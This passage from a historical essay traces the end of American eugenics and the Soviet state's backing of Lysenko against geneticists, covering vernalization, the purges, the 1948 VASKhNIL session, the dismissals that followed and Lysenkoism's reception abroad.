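Official eugenics ended gradually in the United States. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law for sterilizing repeat offenders because it covered chicken thieves but spared embezzlers. The Court left *Buck v. Bell* standing, however, and has never overruled it. Congress abolished the national-origin immigration quotas in 1965. States slowly gave up their sterilization programmes as patients gained legal rights and embarrassment about Nazi Germany grew. Virginia's programme continued until 1972 and North Carolina's until 1977.

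Many geneticists also kept their eugenic hopes. Donohue, in *The Bare Replacement*, finds that Dobzhansky supported involuntary sterilization, and that participants at a 1971 conference sponsored by the National Institutes of Health still worried about intellectually disabled people having children. Donohue also emphasizes that the geneticist Richard Lewontin, later a famous critic of genetic explanations of behaviour, attended a eugenics conference in 1965. This is weaker evidence, because attending the conference does not show that he endorsed eugenics.

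Donohue also found that these geneticists wrote as if they did not know what state health officials were doing, while the officials often sterilized people without mentioning genetics. By then the programmes had their own staff, budgets and routines, and could continue without the theory that had justified them.

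## Why did the Soviet state back Lysenko against its geneticists?

Unlike American and German officials, who could find established scientists to support the sterilization laws they wanted, the Soviet government backed Lysenko against most of its own geneticists. It did so after spending a decade building up their science. When Bateson visited Russia in 1925 at Vavilov's invitation, he concluded that the revolutionary government sincerely wanted to promote research, partly because it saw science as "the best of all propaganda". In January 1929 more than 2,000 people attended a congress of geneticists and breeders in Leningrad, and the country's leaders sent telegrams of welcome. A year later, according to Borinskaya and colleagues, Vavilov wrote to Dobzhansky in the United States that the demand for science was "incredible".

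By then, however, officials increasingly wanted a better harvest next year, which genetics could not give them.

### The demand for quick results

In the late 1920s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms and seized their grain. Harvests suffered and people went hungry. Officials also distrusted the older experts who might have advised them. In 1928 the Shakhty show trial of mining engineers opened a campaign against "bourgeois specialists". This campaign and a shortage of trained staff for new institutes helped Lysenko, a peasant's son who had studied agriculture by correspondence, to rise quickly (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017, *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1*).

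At a plant-breeding station in Azerbaijan, Lysenko studied how temperature affects crops. His winter peas survived the mild winter of 1925–1926, and a front-page article in *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, praised him and greatly exaggerated the result, according to Burda in *Revelations in Science*. Popular accounts trace his later work on vernalization to his father, Denis Lysenko, who kept winter wheat seed cold and damp, sowed it in spring and got a harvest. Hard winters had recently killed much of Ukraine's autumn-sown wheat, so Aleksandr Shlikhter, the Ukrainian minister of agriculture, took an interest in the result and began to promote vernalization as a remedy. In a chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's book, Lukas Joos argues that the newspapers historians once blamed for Lysenko's fame were repeating the opinions of Shlikhter's ministry, whose officials had their own motives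 for favouring him.

In November 1929, four specialists in breeding, genetics and plant physiology discussed vernalization in a farming newspaper. They called it promising but advised comprehensive tests before farms adopted it widely. One plot in one season proves very little, so a proper test would have compared treated and untreated seed side by side on many farms over several years, to separate the effect of chilling from differences in soil and weather. The government ignored the warning and in 1931 ordered farms to adopt the technique.

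Lysenko's theory of heredity probably had little to do with his early success, since officials were equally enthusiastic about projects unrelated to biology. Soyfer (2014), in *Сталин и мошенники в науке* ("Stalin and the Swindlers in Science"), describes a 1931 Moscow conference on drought, which Stalin's close associate Vyacheslav Molotov attended. The delegates cheered Lysenko's report of a great success with vernalized wheat. An engineer called Avdeev proposed a dam across the Volga, four kilometres long and 37 metres high, to send the river over the dry steppe towards the Aral Sea. Another engineer wanted to make rain by ionizing the air from balloons and aeroplanes. Soyfer reports that the authorities welcomed all three ideas, although nobody had done the basic calculations for the two engineering schemes.

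The same impatience hurt the geneticists when the government asked for new crop varieties. They promised them in four to five years, while Lysenko promised them in two to three. Even the geneticists' schedule was ambitious. Hybrids of two wheat varieties carry two different variants of every gene in which the parents differ. Wheat mostly fertilizes itself, and each generation of self-fertilization halves the share of those genes that are still mixed. Counting the season of the cross, seed from the third harvest is still mixed at a quarter of those genes on average, and seed from the fifth at a sixteenth. Breeders need plants that breed nearly true before they can start reliable yield trials, which take several more seasons. Growing extra generations in greenhouses saves some time, but a variety bred in two years has had almost no field trials.

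### What farms reported and what trials found

Lysenko relied heavily on questionnaires that collective farms filled in. A farm chairman who had been ordered to vernalize seed had good reason to report that it had worked, and few farms kept a comparable untreated field. From 1932 Lysenko had his own journal, the *Bulletin of Vernalization*, so he could publish favourable figures without satisfying an independent editor, much as Davenport could at the ERO.

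By Burda's figures, the area of vernalized crops grew from 2.1 million hectares in 1935 to 8.9 million in 1937 and 14 million in 1940, when it made up about 13% of all cultivated land. These numbers show how widely officials imposed the technique, but they don't measure its effect on yields.

In 1935 Petr Konstantinov, a leading plant breeder, examined extensive yield data. According to Burda, he found an average gain of about 4 kg per hectare, while Lysenko claimed about twenty times as much. Burda is a journalist writing for a general audience and does not describe the trials, so his figures should be read with some caution. Borinskaya and colleagues put ordinary wheat yields in the 1940s at 700 to 800 kg per hectare. Compared with those yields, the gain Konstantinov found was about 0.5%, too small for a farmer to notice, and the gain Lysenko claimed was around 10%.

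Even a 10% gain might not have made vernalization worthwhile. Workers had to moisten, chill and turn tonnes of grain by hand, and the damp seed was more likely to develop smut, a fungal disease. Burda says that farms had to sow twice as much seed to make up for damaged grains. Farmers usually sow well over 80 kg of wheat per hectare, so doubling that would have used more grain than Lysenko claimed to gain. Borinskaya and colleagues agree that by 1935 vernalization had proved too laborious to be practical, and sometimes harmful because treated seed germinated less well.

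### Vavilov's help

Vavilov was one of Lysenko's most useful early supporters, though he later died for opposing him. He praised Lysenko's work at the international genetics congress in Ithaca, New York, in 1932. His support was sensible because Lysenko's work on chilling seeds could help Vavilov's institute cross plants from its worldwide collection. Plants from distant regions often flower at different times when they grow in one place, but chilling the seed of some varieties could bring their flowering times together.

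Vavilov valued vernalization as a laboratory technique, but his praise lent authority to officials' promotion of it as a way to increase harvests. After the famine of 1932–1933, in which about six million people died, the Soviet agriculture minister, Iakov Iakovlev, told Vavilov to give Lysenko full assistance. Borinskaya and colleagues believe that Vavilov did so in good faith.

In *Wishful Science*, Roll-Hansen (2008) describes the Lysenko affair as a severe case of an old dilemma for intellectuals, between scientific truthfulness and political loyalty. In the early 1930s Vavilov may not have felt this dilemma, because he could honestly support both Lysenko's experiments and the government's plans for agriculture. In his 1935 article *Советское научное растениеводство* ("Soviet Scientific Plant Growing"), Vavilov wrote that Soviet science had become one of the foundations of socialist construction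 and had to come closer to the practical tasks of farming. Many scientists justify their funding this way, but Vavilov was accepting practical success as the test of his science when officials controlled the reports of success.

### Blaming enemies

When vernalization gave disappointing results, Lysenko told a congress of collective farmers in February 1935 that class enemies, some of them scientists, had obstructed his work. Stalin, who was in the audience, called out, "Bravo, Comrade Lysenko, bravo!"

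Blaming poor harvests on sabotage made it dangerous to collect evidence against Lysenko. A farm chairman who reported a poor harvest risked an investigation, and an agronomist who published a negative trial looked like a saboteur, so favourable reports became more common whether or not the method worked. Lysenko also made new promises before anyone had established whether the old ones had been met. Vavilov lost the presidency of VASKhNIL in 1935, the year Lysenko became a member.

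Lysenko was also extending his claims from the timing of flowering to heredity in general. His main collaborator, Isaak Prezent, a philosopher skilled at political argument, helped him connect vernalization to Darwin and Marx. Geneticists could no longer treat Lysenko as an agronomist with an overrated farming technique, because he was now telling breeders to ignore Mendel. Genetics was also politically vulnerable because of its connection with eugenics, a problem that wheat trials could not solve.

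### Soviet eugenics

The zoologist Nikolai Kol'tsov founded the Russian Eugenics Society in 1920, and the Soviet health ministry gave eugenic research some money. The society's members mostly studied human heredity, tracing the families of eminent Russians and collecting information about inherited diseases. Most opposed sterilization, which Russia never adopted. But they shared some of Galton's preferences. In 1921 Kol'tsov said the state must above all take care of the strong and help them raise large families. *Resonance*, a chapter of Krementsov's history of Russian eugenics, suggests that fears for the educated class after years of war and emigration made this idea attractive. Younger Marxist members considered it snobbish and wanted a "proletarian" eugenics instead.

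One of the Marxists, the geneticist Aleksandr Serebrovskii, did the movement great harm in 1929. He proposed to inseminate women with sperm from outstanding men, each of whom might father up to 10,000 children. He also wrote that the country could probably finish the five-year plan in two and a half years if it could rid its population of hereditary illness. Stalin's favourite slogans concerned coal, oil and steel, and Serebrovskii seemed to be making fun of them. In 1930 the newspaper *Izvestia* printed a mocking poem called "Eugenics" by Demian Bednyi, a well-known poet who lived in the Kremlin, and Serebrovskii had to apologise.

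According to *Resonance*, the authorities were inspecting every learned society that year, and Kol'tsov let his lapse rather than give the security services a list of its members. Some historians say instead that the government banned eugenics. Kol'tsov and his colleagues continued much of the research under other names, first "anthropogenetics" and then medical genetics.

Solomon Levit, a doctor and Communist from a poor Jewish family, led the new field. He had spent a year with Muller in Texas and two months in Davenport's department at Cold Spring Harbor. In 1935 his Moscow centre became the world's first institute of medical genetics, and it ran large studies of twins and hereditary diseases. Davenport, a leading eugenicist, told American colleagues, "Russia is taking the lead away from the United States in this subject", but his praise was not much help to Levit in Moscow.

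### Muller's letter to Stalin

Muller, who was working in Vavilov's institute, thought he could still win the government over to eugenics. In May 1936, on Levit's advice, he sent Stalin a copy of *Out of the Night* and a long letter. He wrote that "true eugenics can only be a product of socialism" and proposed artificially inseminating willing women with sperm from gifted men. According to Indiana University Libraries' *In the USSR*, Muller believed Soviet critics were condemning all of genetics for the faults of a small reactionary group. He wanted to show the Communist Party an egalitarian alternative.

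The letter was a serious misjudgement because it tied genetics even more closely to eugenics and revived much of the plan that had made Serebrovskii a public joke six years earlier. Muller heard nothing for months. Early in 1937 he learned that Stalin had read the book, disliked it and was apparently preparing an attack on it, according to Indiana University Libraries' *Leaving the USSR*. Vavilov urged him to leave the country.

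### Genetics as a "fascist science"

In December 1936 VASKhNIL held a week of debates on genetics. Lysenko's supporters called the subject foreign, bourgeois, racist and fascist, and pointed to its connection with eugenics. Lysenko accused Kol'tsov and Serebrovskii of promoting "bourgeois eugenics". The charge was effective because both men had been eugenicists and the Nazis were then sterilizing people in the name of heredity. However, the political opinions of geneticists have no bearing on whether genes exist or whether chilling changes them. Soviet geneticists had also been publicly attacking Nazi race theory for years.

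Muller replied that Lamarck's theory was the racist one. If people inherit the effects of their parents' living conditions, generations of poverty must have damaged the heredity of workers, peasants and colonized peoples. Under Mendel's theory, hardship does not change their genes. This answered the accusation well but did not prove Mendel right, because a true theory can have unwelcome consequences. The organisers left Muller's speech out of the published record.

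The geneticists did not clearly lose the debate, and VASKhNIL afterwards gave them considerable new funds. But the Politburo, the Party's highest committee, postponed the international genetics congress planned for Moscow in 1937, and the organisers moved it to Edinburgh. When it met there in August 1939, Time reported that 50 Soviet delegates were missing, including Vavilov, who was to have been its president.

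The state shut down medical genetics. Levit had lost his Party membership over alleged links with Stalin's opponents, and a Party journal had accused him and his colleagues of fascist views, before he lost his post in December 1936. At a health ministry meeting the following May, even the study of twins counted as a fascist method. The ministry closed the institute, and in 1938 the police arrested Levit, and he was executed.

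Lysenko called genetics fascist only while the label was convenient. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany. When the two sides debated again that October, Lysenko stopped using the label, and the geneticists stopped boasting about their antifascism. Otherwise, both largely repeated what they had said three years before.

### The purge and Vavilov's arrest

Between 1936 and 1938 the police shot 12 of VASKhNIL's 52 academicians on false charges. They included Aleksandr Muralov, who had succeeded Vavilov as president, and both of his deputies. In April 1937 Lysenko complained at a meeting that the academy's leaders were not supporting his work. Officials arrested the three men soon afterwards, and Lysenko became president in 1938.

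The complaint probably made matters worse for these men, but the purge was killing people in every profession, including many who had never heard of Lysenko. Nobody knows exactly how many geneticists and agronomists it killed. Siegelbaum notes in *Lysenkoism in Biology* that genetic research survived both the purge and Vavilov's arrest. The purge helped Lysenko mainly by removing senior people who stood in his way and frightening many who remained.

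The October 1939 debate also settled nothing. Geneticists had asked for it by writing to Andrei Zhdanov, one of Stalin's deputies. The Party philosophers who judged it rebuked Lysenko for using his official powers against opponents but agreed with him that genetics was impractical and anti-Darwinist.

In June, Lysenko and Prezent had complained directly to Molotov, the prime minister, that Vavilov made anti-Soviet remarks and was trying "to give the impression of science being persecuted in our country". Borinskaya and colleagues believe that this complaint led to Vavilov's arrest in August 1940. Burda adds that the warrant listed Vavilov's opposition to Lysenko among his offences. A court sentenced him to death in July 1941. The authorities commuted the sentence to 20 years in a camp the following summer, but he starved in prison and died on 26 January 1943.

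Lysenko took over Vavilov's Institute of Genetics. Johann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov's, became head of the plant institute in Leningrad and dismissed nearly all of Vavilov's followers. At least ten of the plant institute's leading researchers were shot or died in prison, and twelve more spent years in prison or exile.

### The letters of October 1947

After the Second World War, the geneticists seemed to be recovering. Biologists and plant breeders flooded the Party's Central Committee with complaints about Lysenko. The plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak, who had gained some influence in government, asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" of criticism. Dobzhansky translated one of Lysenko's books into English in 1946 so that foreign biologists could judge it. The geneticist Nikolai Dubinin won election to the Academy of Sciences over Lysenko's objections.

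Foreign support helped the geneticists while Britain and the United States were Soviet allies, but in 1947 it became evidence of disloyalty. DeJong-Lambert and Krementsov think the start of the Cold War ruined the geneticists' campaign, which had been going well. Borinskaya and colleagues believe Lysenko was certain to win anyway. Another famine had killed about two million people, and Stalin needed both a promise of better harvests and someone to blame.

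Lysenko was again making such a promise. In late 1946 Stalin had given him 200 grams of seed of branched wheat, which has several heads on one stalk. Earlier attempts to turn it into a useful crop had failed, but Lysenko said he could do it in two or three years by "retraining" the plants. He eventually promised 15,000 kg per hectare, about 20 times the normal yield.

On 27 October 1947 Lysenko wrote to Stalin about this work. He spent much of the letter asking for help against geneticists, whose science, he claimed, served eugenics and racism in the West and had no connection with farming. He could still use the eugenics accusation eleven years after the December debate, although the Soviet eugenics movement had ended long before. It also suited the new hostility to the West.

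Stalin answered four days later. He wrote that Michurin's theory was the only scientific one and that "the future belongs to Michurin", and he promised the Party's support. Soviet biologists did not know that Stalin had chosen a side, and they thought the argument was still open. In November four leading scientists from different fields criticized Lysenko in a national newspaper, and conferences at Moscow University discussed his errors that month and again in February 1948.

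### Historians' explanations

Marxist doctrine explains the language of the dispute better than its result, although the most familiar explanation is that Marxism required a theory like Lysenko's. Some Marxists did prefer Lamarck, since his theory implied that a better society would permanently improve people's heredity. But the geneticists Levit and Serebrovskii were also Marxists, and both sides quoted the same authorities. Stalin does not seem to have insisted on a Marxist biology. The historian Kirill Rossianov found that when Stalin edited Lysenko's address for the August 1948 session, he mocked a claim that every science has a class character, asking in the margin about mathematics and Darwinism.

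The crisis in farming explains more. Siegelbaum emphasizes that political leaders were desperate for food and liked Lysenko's plain, "proletarian" speech. Donner's *Tapaus Lysenko* ("The Lysenko Case") connects the affair to a wider policy. Soviet planners expected socialism to produce large, goal-directed research programmes that closely connected theory and practice, and they were already discussing how to measure scientific output in 1929. This policy favoured people who promised a result by a fixed date.

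A food crisis does not always lead a government to adopt a bad remedy. In another chapter of deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's book, Olga Elina examines Nikolai and Boris Demchinsky, a father and son who had earlier offered a technique similar to Lysenko's as a cure for food shortages. Russia rejected it. A desire for higher yields also cannot explain why officials kept supporting Lysenko after his methods had failed. They had ordered the whole country to use vernalization. Admitting that it didn't work would have raised the question of who was responsible, and Lysenko's talk of saboteurs let them blame others.

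Rivalry among scientists explains much of the timing of the state's support for Lysenko. Geneticists were victims, but they also requested debates, lobbied officials and recruited foreign allies. Lysenko recruited ministers and philosophers, and each side gained or lost influence when politics changed. Such rivalry was ordinary, but Lysenko's side was willing to denounce its opponents to a government that executed people.

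Stalin's own beliefs finally decided the matter. Soyfer reports that in a conversation with philosophers in December 1930, Stalin ranked Lamarck above Darwin and rejected Weismann. Soyfer is a fierce critic who also accuses Stalin of poisoning Lenin, but this part of his account is confirmed by the letter of October 1947, in which Stalin dismissed people who deny the inheritance of acquired traits. Times Higher Education's *Why dogma into science won't go*, a review of Roll-Hansen's book on Lysenko, warns against reducing the affair to a man who won Stalin's backing for a wrong theory. The dates support this warning, since Stalin held these views for at least 17 years while the government kept funding genetics. His views therefore cannot explain the rise of vernalization or why genetics survived the debates of 1936 and 1939, but they do explain why nobody could save genetics once he intervened.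 In 1948, according to a witness quoted in Marxistarkiv's *Stalin och Lysenko*, he told senior colleagues that they must support Lysenko and crush "our own Morganists".

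## How was agreement with Lysenko enforced, and where did enforcement fail?

Soviet biologists could still criticize Lysenko in public in July 1948, but by the second week of August they could no longer do so safely. Nobody had produced important new evidence in the meantime. The change came from a session of VASKhNIL, which Lysenko organised with Stalin's approval, and from the dismissals that followed. The government got nearly all Soviet biologists to agree with Lysenko in public, but it was less successful at changing what they believed, and the doctrine had a mixed reception abroad.

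### The August session

Georgy Malenkov, a senior Party official, sent Lysenko's draft speech to Stalin's country house on 23 July. According to Marxistarkiv, Stalin received Malenkov and Lysenko in the Kremlin on the night of 27 July, four days before the session opened. Stalin had already edited the speech and cut back its references to class.

Kojevnikov (1996), in *President of Stalin's Academy*, compares the session to a Party congress. Party members could argue before a congress met, but after the vote the losing side had to dissolve and the debate was over. Lysenko kept his preparations secret, and most of his critics did not attend. The government had just appointed 35 full members to the academy, and 15 of them spoke in his favour.

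About 700 people came, including economists and farm machinery operators as well as biologists. Lysenko's speech took up the first day, and on the second the delegates visited his experimental station at Gorki Leninskie, near Moscow, to see his branched wheat. *Pravda* printed the speech on 4 August. Borinskaya and colleagues write that until then, some participants believed the Party would not decide a scientific question.

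Only eight of the 56 speakers defended genetics or asked for open discussion. They mostly asked that both schools be free to work, and did not dispute Lysenko's supposed successes in farming. The physiologist Boris Zavadovskii pointed out that farms had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. Joseph Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations, predicted that biologists would soon understand the nature of genes, less than five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

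On the last day, 7 August, *Pravda* printed an apology to Stalin from Yuri Zhdanov, the Party official in charge of science, who had criticized Lysenko that April. In his closing remarks, translated in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (Lysenko, 1948), Lysenko first answered a note about the Central Committee's attitude to his speech. He announced that the committee "has examined my report and approved it", and the audience stood and applauded. He then showed his grafted tomatoes to the botanist Petr Zhukovskii, who, according to Lysenko, had promised to change his mind if he saw real hybrids.

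Three of the eight defenders of genetics, including Zhukovskii, recanted immediately, and four more recanted later. Nobody in the hall could have known whether the evidence from tomatoes or the Central Committee had persuaded Zhukovskii. Rapoport refused to recant, so the Party expelled him, and he could not return to science for about ten years.

### Dismissals and destroyed stocks

On 9 August the Central Committee's secretariat began replacing the heads of the main biology and agriculture colleges. Vasilii Nemchinov, who had defended geneticists at the session, lost the directorship of Moscow's agricultural academy to a supporter of Lysenko. Prezent took over the biology faculty at Moscow University. On 23 August the minister of higher education, Sergei Kaftanov, ordered the dismissal of those who had "actively fought against Michurinists". Universities also had to rebuild their courses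 around Lysenko's doctrine, so lecturers could not avoid the issue by staying silent.

The geneticist Vladimir Strunnikov, who later led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, reported that universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers that autumn, including 66 professors. He estimated that several thousand people were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership after the session. Sergei Chetverikov, a pioneer of population genetics, resigned from his university, saying that no geneticist would believe him if he gave up genetics. At least three biologists killed themselves, including the plant physiologist Dmitrii Sabinin, who had criticized Lysenko in a national newspaper in November 1947.

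Iurii Polianskii, who lost his post at Leningrad University, said in 1987 that people had been less afraid for themselves than of breaking under torture and incriminating their friends.

Officials also had textbooks destroyed, including Ivan Schmalhausen's on Darwinism. Laboratories lost their mutant strains, such as fruit flies with known mutations, which geneticists had bred for years. Without these strains, even scientists who privately rejected Lysenko could not continue their research. Leningrad University resumed lectures on genetics in 1955, but no new Soviet textbook on the subject appeared until 1963. By then many biology students had graduated without learning any genetics.

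### What scientists believed in private

About 86% of the speakers at the session supported Lysenko, but some of them did not believe what they said. The breeder Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov, had used genetic methods to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He told the session that his work was based on Michurinist biology, but Borinskaya and colleagues think his own description of it showed otherwise. Such lip service protected breeders and let them continue useful work, but it also allowed Lysenko to take credit for varieties bred with genetic methods.

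The physicist Sergei Vavilov, Nikolai's younger brother, had been president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences since 1945. Before the session he supported a plan for a second genetics institute, outside Lysenko's control. He attended the session as a guest and said nothing. At a leadership meeting on 24–26 August, he criticized the academy's earlier neutrality and promised to eliminate "reactionary-idealistic biology". He wrote in his diary, "Everything is so sad and shameful."

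At that meeting the academy also replaced its head of biology, the physiologist Leon Orbeli. Borinskaya and colleagues say that Orbeli refused to repent, while Kojevnikov says that he tried but sounded insincere. Lysenko was the obvious successor, but Vavilov chose the biochemist Aleksandr Oparin, whom Kojevnikov describes as more neutral and Borinskaya and colleagues describe as a supporter of Lysenko.

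The academy lost fewer staff than the universities, which Borinskaya and colleagues credit to Vavilov's compromise. He probably saved some careers, but he also gave Lysenko the public endorsement of the country's most respected scientific body, while the views he recorded in his diary remained private.

### Suspicion of foreign science

In the Soviet Union of 1948, foreign support counted against a theory, even though scientists usually have more reason to believe a result when researchers in several countries reach it independently. In its resolution of 26 August, translated in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Party Control of Science-Genetics* (1948), the academy ordered biologists to fight "toadyism and servility to foreign pseudo-science". At the session, delegates sat under a banner quoting Stalin that placed the humblest Soviet citizen above any foreign bigwig.

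This campaign had begun the year before, when the Party accused two medical researchers, Nina Kliueva and Grigory Roskin, of giving away state secrets by arranging to publish a book in the United States. The government set up "courts of honour" to punish unpatriotic behaviour. The plant geneticist Anton Zhebrak faced one in 1947 for an article in the American journal *Science* that criticized Lysenko. Soviet geneticists therefore could not safely ask foreign colleagues to check a disputed result, and any support from abroad made them look disloyal. In July 1948, at a genetics congress in Stockholm, Muller called opposition to Lysenkoism one of the main tasks of the world's scientists. His appeal for help was reasonable, but it probably confirmed Soviet officials' suspicions.

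Western geneticists also judged an idea partly by who supported it when they rejected graft hybrids, which are hybrids created by grafting, after Lysenko took up the idea. Darwin had named such plants in 1868 and tried for years to make one, and biologists had neither confirmed nor ruled out their existence by Lysenko's time. *The Graft Hybrid* (2024), a history of attempts to create them, presents them as the most credible part of Lysenko's biology.

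In 2014 Ignacia Fuentes and colleagues showed that whole sets of chromosomes can pass between cells where two tobacco plants are grafted together. The finding does not support Lysenko, who claimed that heredity could pass through a graft without chromosomes. But it suggests that geneticists could have learned something from graft hybrids if they had been less embarrassed to study them.

### Why physics escaped

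After the August session, some physicists at Moscow University took the opportunity to accuse their rivals in the Academy of Sciences of admiring the West and of "idealism", which meant treating the physical world as dependent on the mind. Ichikawa, in *Soviet Physicists during the War*, warns against exaggerating the role of ideology in this dispute and emphasizes jealousy and wartime grievances.

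A committee spent three months preparing a national physics conference for March 1949. It reserved a hall for 600 participants, approved most of the speeches in advance and told two physicists to criticize their own mistakes. Its draft resolution accused leading physicists, including Lev Landau, of servility to the West. On 9 April the Central Committee's secretariat postponed the conference without setting a new date, and it never took place.

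The usual explanation is that the government needed physicists to build an atomic bomb. In the most popular version, Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific head, warned Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, that the conference would harm the work. Kojevnikov found no document supporting this story. Kurchatov had not yet proved that he could build a bomb, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949. Kojevnikov thinks that skilful bureaucratic manoeuvring, and perhaps luck, saved the physicists. But Vizgin (1999), in *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, maintains that physicists did use their nuclear weapons work to protect themselves.

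The bomb probably offered some protection even if Kurchatov never made his appeal. According to Kojevnikov, the accusers left scientists in the bomb project alone, and none of them called quantum mechanics itself idealistic. He thinks the conference would have changed who ran Soviet physics, but would not have banned a theory. The government also had more reason to care whether its physics was correct, because nobody could fake a nuclear explosion for long, whereas farm officials could report good harvests that had never happened.

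Some genetics research continued within the atomic bomb project, because the project needed people who understood radiation damage and Lysenko had no authority over it. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* (Harper, 2017) describes how the authorities took the geneticist Nikolai Timoféeff-Ressovsky from a prison camp, where he was close to death, and put him in charge of a radiation research unit staffed by prisoners. His students later directed Moscow's revived institute of medical genetics.

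Other sciences had different outcomes. In 1950 Olga Lepeshinskaia won official praise for claiming that cells can form from non-cellular matter. That June, however, Stalin rejected the "new doctrine on language" of Nikolai Marr, an anti-Western revolutionary, and restored the traditional linguistics that scholars also practised abroad. These cases support the view in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* that the outcome in genetics was less typical of Soviet science than people often think.

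### East Germany's experiments

Borinskaya and colleagues write that East Germany did not support Michurinist biology and that the zoologist Georg Schneider, in Jena, was almost the only scientist who tried to demonstrate the inheritance of acquired traits. Hoßfeld, Simunek and Levit (2023), in *Moscow 1955*, describe wider support for Lysenkoism, with four main centres in Berlin, Halle, Leipzig and Jena. The ruling party often told its members to support the doctrine, and many universities stopped lecturing on genetics for several years. The strongest resistance came from research institutes.

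Its leader was Hans Stubbe, a plant geneticist who directed an institute at Gatersleben. In 1951 he also became president of East Germany's new academy of agricultural sciences, which made him Lysenko's official counterpart. According to Harper, Stubbe avoided attacking Lysenko openly. He said that Lysenko was bound to be right, but that the rest of the world would need more evidence. His institute then repeated Lysenko's experiments under careful controls.

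Stubbe used mutant tomatoes to test Lysenko's claim that seeds from a grafted plant sometimes grow into plants with traits of its graft partner. Mutants with well-understood inheritance make it easier to tell a real change from an accidental cross. His colleague Helmut Böhme ran parallel tests on ordinary varieties. In a memorial address, *Gedanken zum 100. Geburtstag von Hans Stubbe* (Böhme, 2002), Böhme recalls that both sets of results were negative. They appeared in German journals in 1954. A year later the institute reported on its test of Lysenko's claim that winter wheat could become spring wheat.

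Hoßfeld and colleagues add that Stubbe's group found contaminated material and careless procedures in much of the Lysenkoists' work. Critics had suggested these ordinary explanations for the tomatoes and the "converted" wheat. Böhme says later writers credited the Gatersleben experiments with helping genetics recover in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. He took part in the work, so he may overrate its influence, but the experiments were tests that Soviet geneticists could no longer run.

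Even a believer could see that Lysenko's experiments were flawed. In the summer of 1955, Schneider's former assistant Werner Otto, who had won an award for applying Michurin's teaching, visited Lysenko with an East German delegation. Lysenko told them that lentils had repeatedly produced vetch, a different species, in one Soviet region. Otto found the fertilizer trials at Gorki Leninskie visually impressive, but wrote in his travel notes that they did not meet the requirements of an exact experiment at all. Nobody had measured the nutrients in the soil.

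Stubbe had advantages that Soviet geneticists lacked. He held high office, and the East German authorities were unsure about Lysenko. Until 1961 East German scientists could also leave fairly easily through West Berlin, so the government risked losing them if it pressed too hard.

### Lysenkoism in other countries

| Country | Reception of Lysenko's doctrine |
|---|---|
| Poland | The authorities imposed it; articles in its favour disappeared from the press after 1956 |
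| Hungary | Open criticism began in 1953 |
| Czechoslovakia | Most biologists rejected it by the late 1950s |
| Romania | It lasted until the mid-1960s |
| China | The authorities persecuted geneticists but officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956 |
| Japan | Scientists discussed it seriously until the mid-1950s, without compulsion |

The dates for Hungary, Poland and China suggest that politics mattered more than new experiments. Stalin died in 1953, and Khrushchev denounced him in February 1956. Japan's government, by contrast, did not force anyone to accept Lysenko. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute his appeal there to anti-American feeling, a lack of advanced genetics and the promise of better harvests. Many Japanese scientists also did not know what had happened at the August session, so they may have mistaken enforced agreement among Soviet biologists for a real consensus.

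In China, the population geneticist C. C. Li had to give up his professorship in Beijing after the 1949 revolution and spent the rest of his career in the United States. Some popular accounts blame Lysenko for the Chinese famine of 1959–1961, which killed tens of millions of people. He may have contributed. In 1958 the government told farmers to plant crops much closer together, which fits his claim that plants of the same species do not compete, but overcrowded plants yield less grain.

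However, China had already rehabilitated genetics by then, and its government had other reasons to promise enormous harvests. Historians attribute the deaths mainly to forced collectivisation, the movement of farm workers into industry, and grain seizures based on inflated harvest reports. Nobody can say with confidence what share resulted from close planting.

Communist scientists in the West had to choose between their party and their science. The French biologist Jacques Monod denounced Lysenko and left the Communist Party. Muller resigned from the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Haldane was slower to criticize Lysenko. When opponents asked for proof of the doctrine, he and the British biologist Anne McLaren cited graft hybrids. The physicist J. D. Bernal denied that anything was wrong with Lysenko's views. Haldane and Bernal had recognized class bias in eugenics partly because of their politics,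 which also made them slow to see the faults in Lysenkoism.

### How Lysenko lost power

Stalin's support for Lysenko weakened before his own death. He received reports of Lysenko's failures, and in 1951 Prezent lost all his posts and his Party membership. In 1952, with Stalin's permission, the *Botanical Journal* published an attack by Nikolai Turbin on Lysenko's theory that one species can turn directly into another. Turbin had taken over a genetics department in Leningrad after the dismissals of 1948. His article suggests that even people who had gained from Lysenko's victory might criticize him once it was safe.

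Khrushchev then came to power and accepted Lysenko's new promises of higher yields, but his government also relaxed censorship and repression. In 1955 three Leningrad biologists wrote to the Party leadership demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance, and more than 300 scientists signed the letter. They included Landau and leading figures in the nuclear and space programmes, whom the government could hardly punish because it needed their work. The letter shows that the nearly complete public agreement after 1948 had hidden serious opposition, although it does not show what proportion of Soviet scientists opposed Lysenko, since people chose whether to sign.

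Lysenko lost the presidency of VASKhNIL the following year but continued to advise Khrushchev on agriculture. Physics institutes began setting up genetics laboratories in 1956–1957, and the Academy of Sciences opened an institute of cytology and genetics in Novosibirsk. The discovery of DNA's structure had already made Lysenko's denial of genes look absurd, even to many people outside biology, but he kept government support until Khrushchev fell in October 1964.

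In 1965 a commission from the Academy of Sciences inspected the farm at Gorki Leninskie, where Lysenko claimed to have bred cows with richer milk. It found that the herd's milk yield had fallen and that the farm had received far better supplies than ordinary farms. Officials could have ordered such an inspection years earlier.

Many of Lysenko's supporters kept their jobs. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of VASKhNIL from 1965 to 1978. Criticism of Lysenko remained risky until the mid-1980s. The biologist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the affair that circulated illegally in the Soviet Union. After it came out in English, the authorities confined him to a psychiatric hospital and later stripped him of his citizenship while he was in London.

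### The Russian revival

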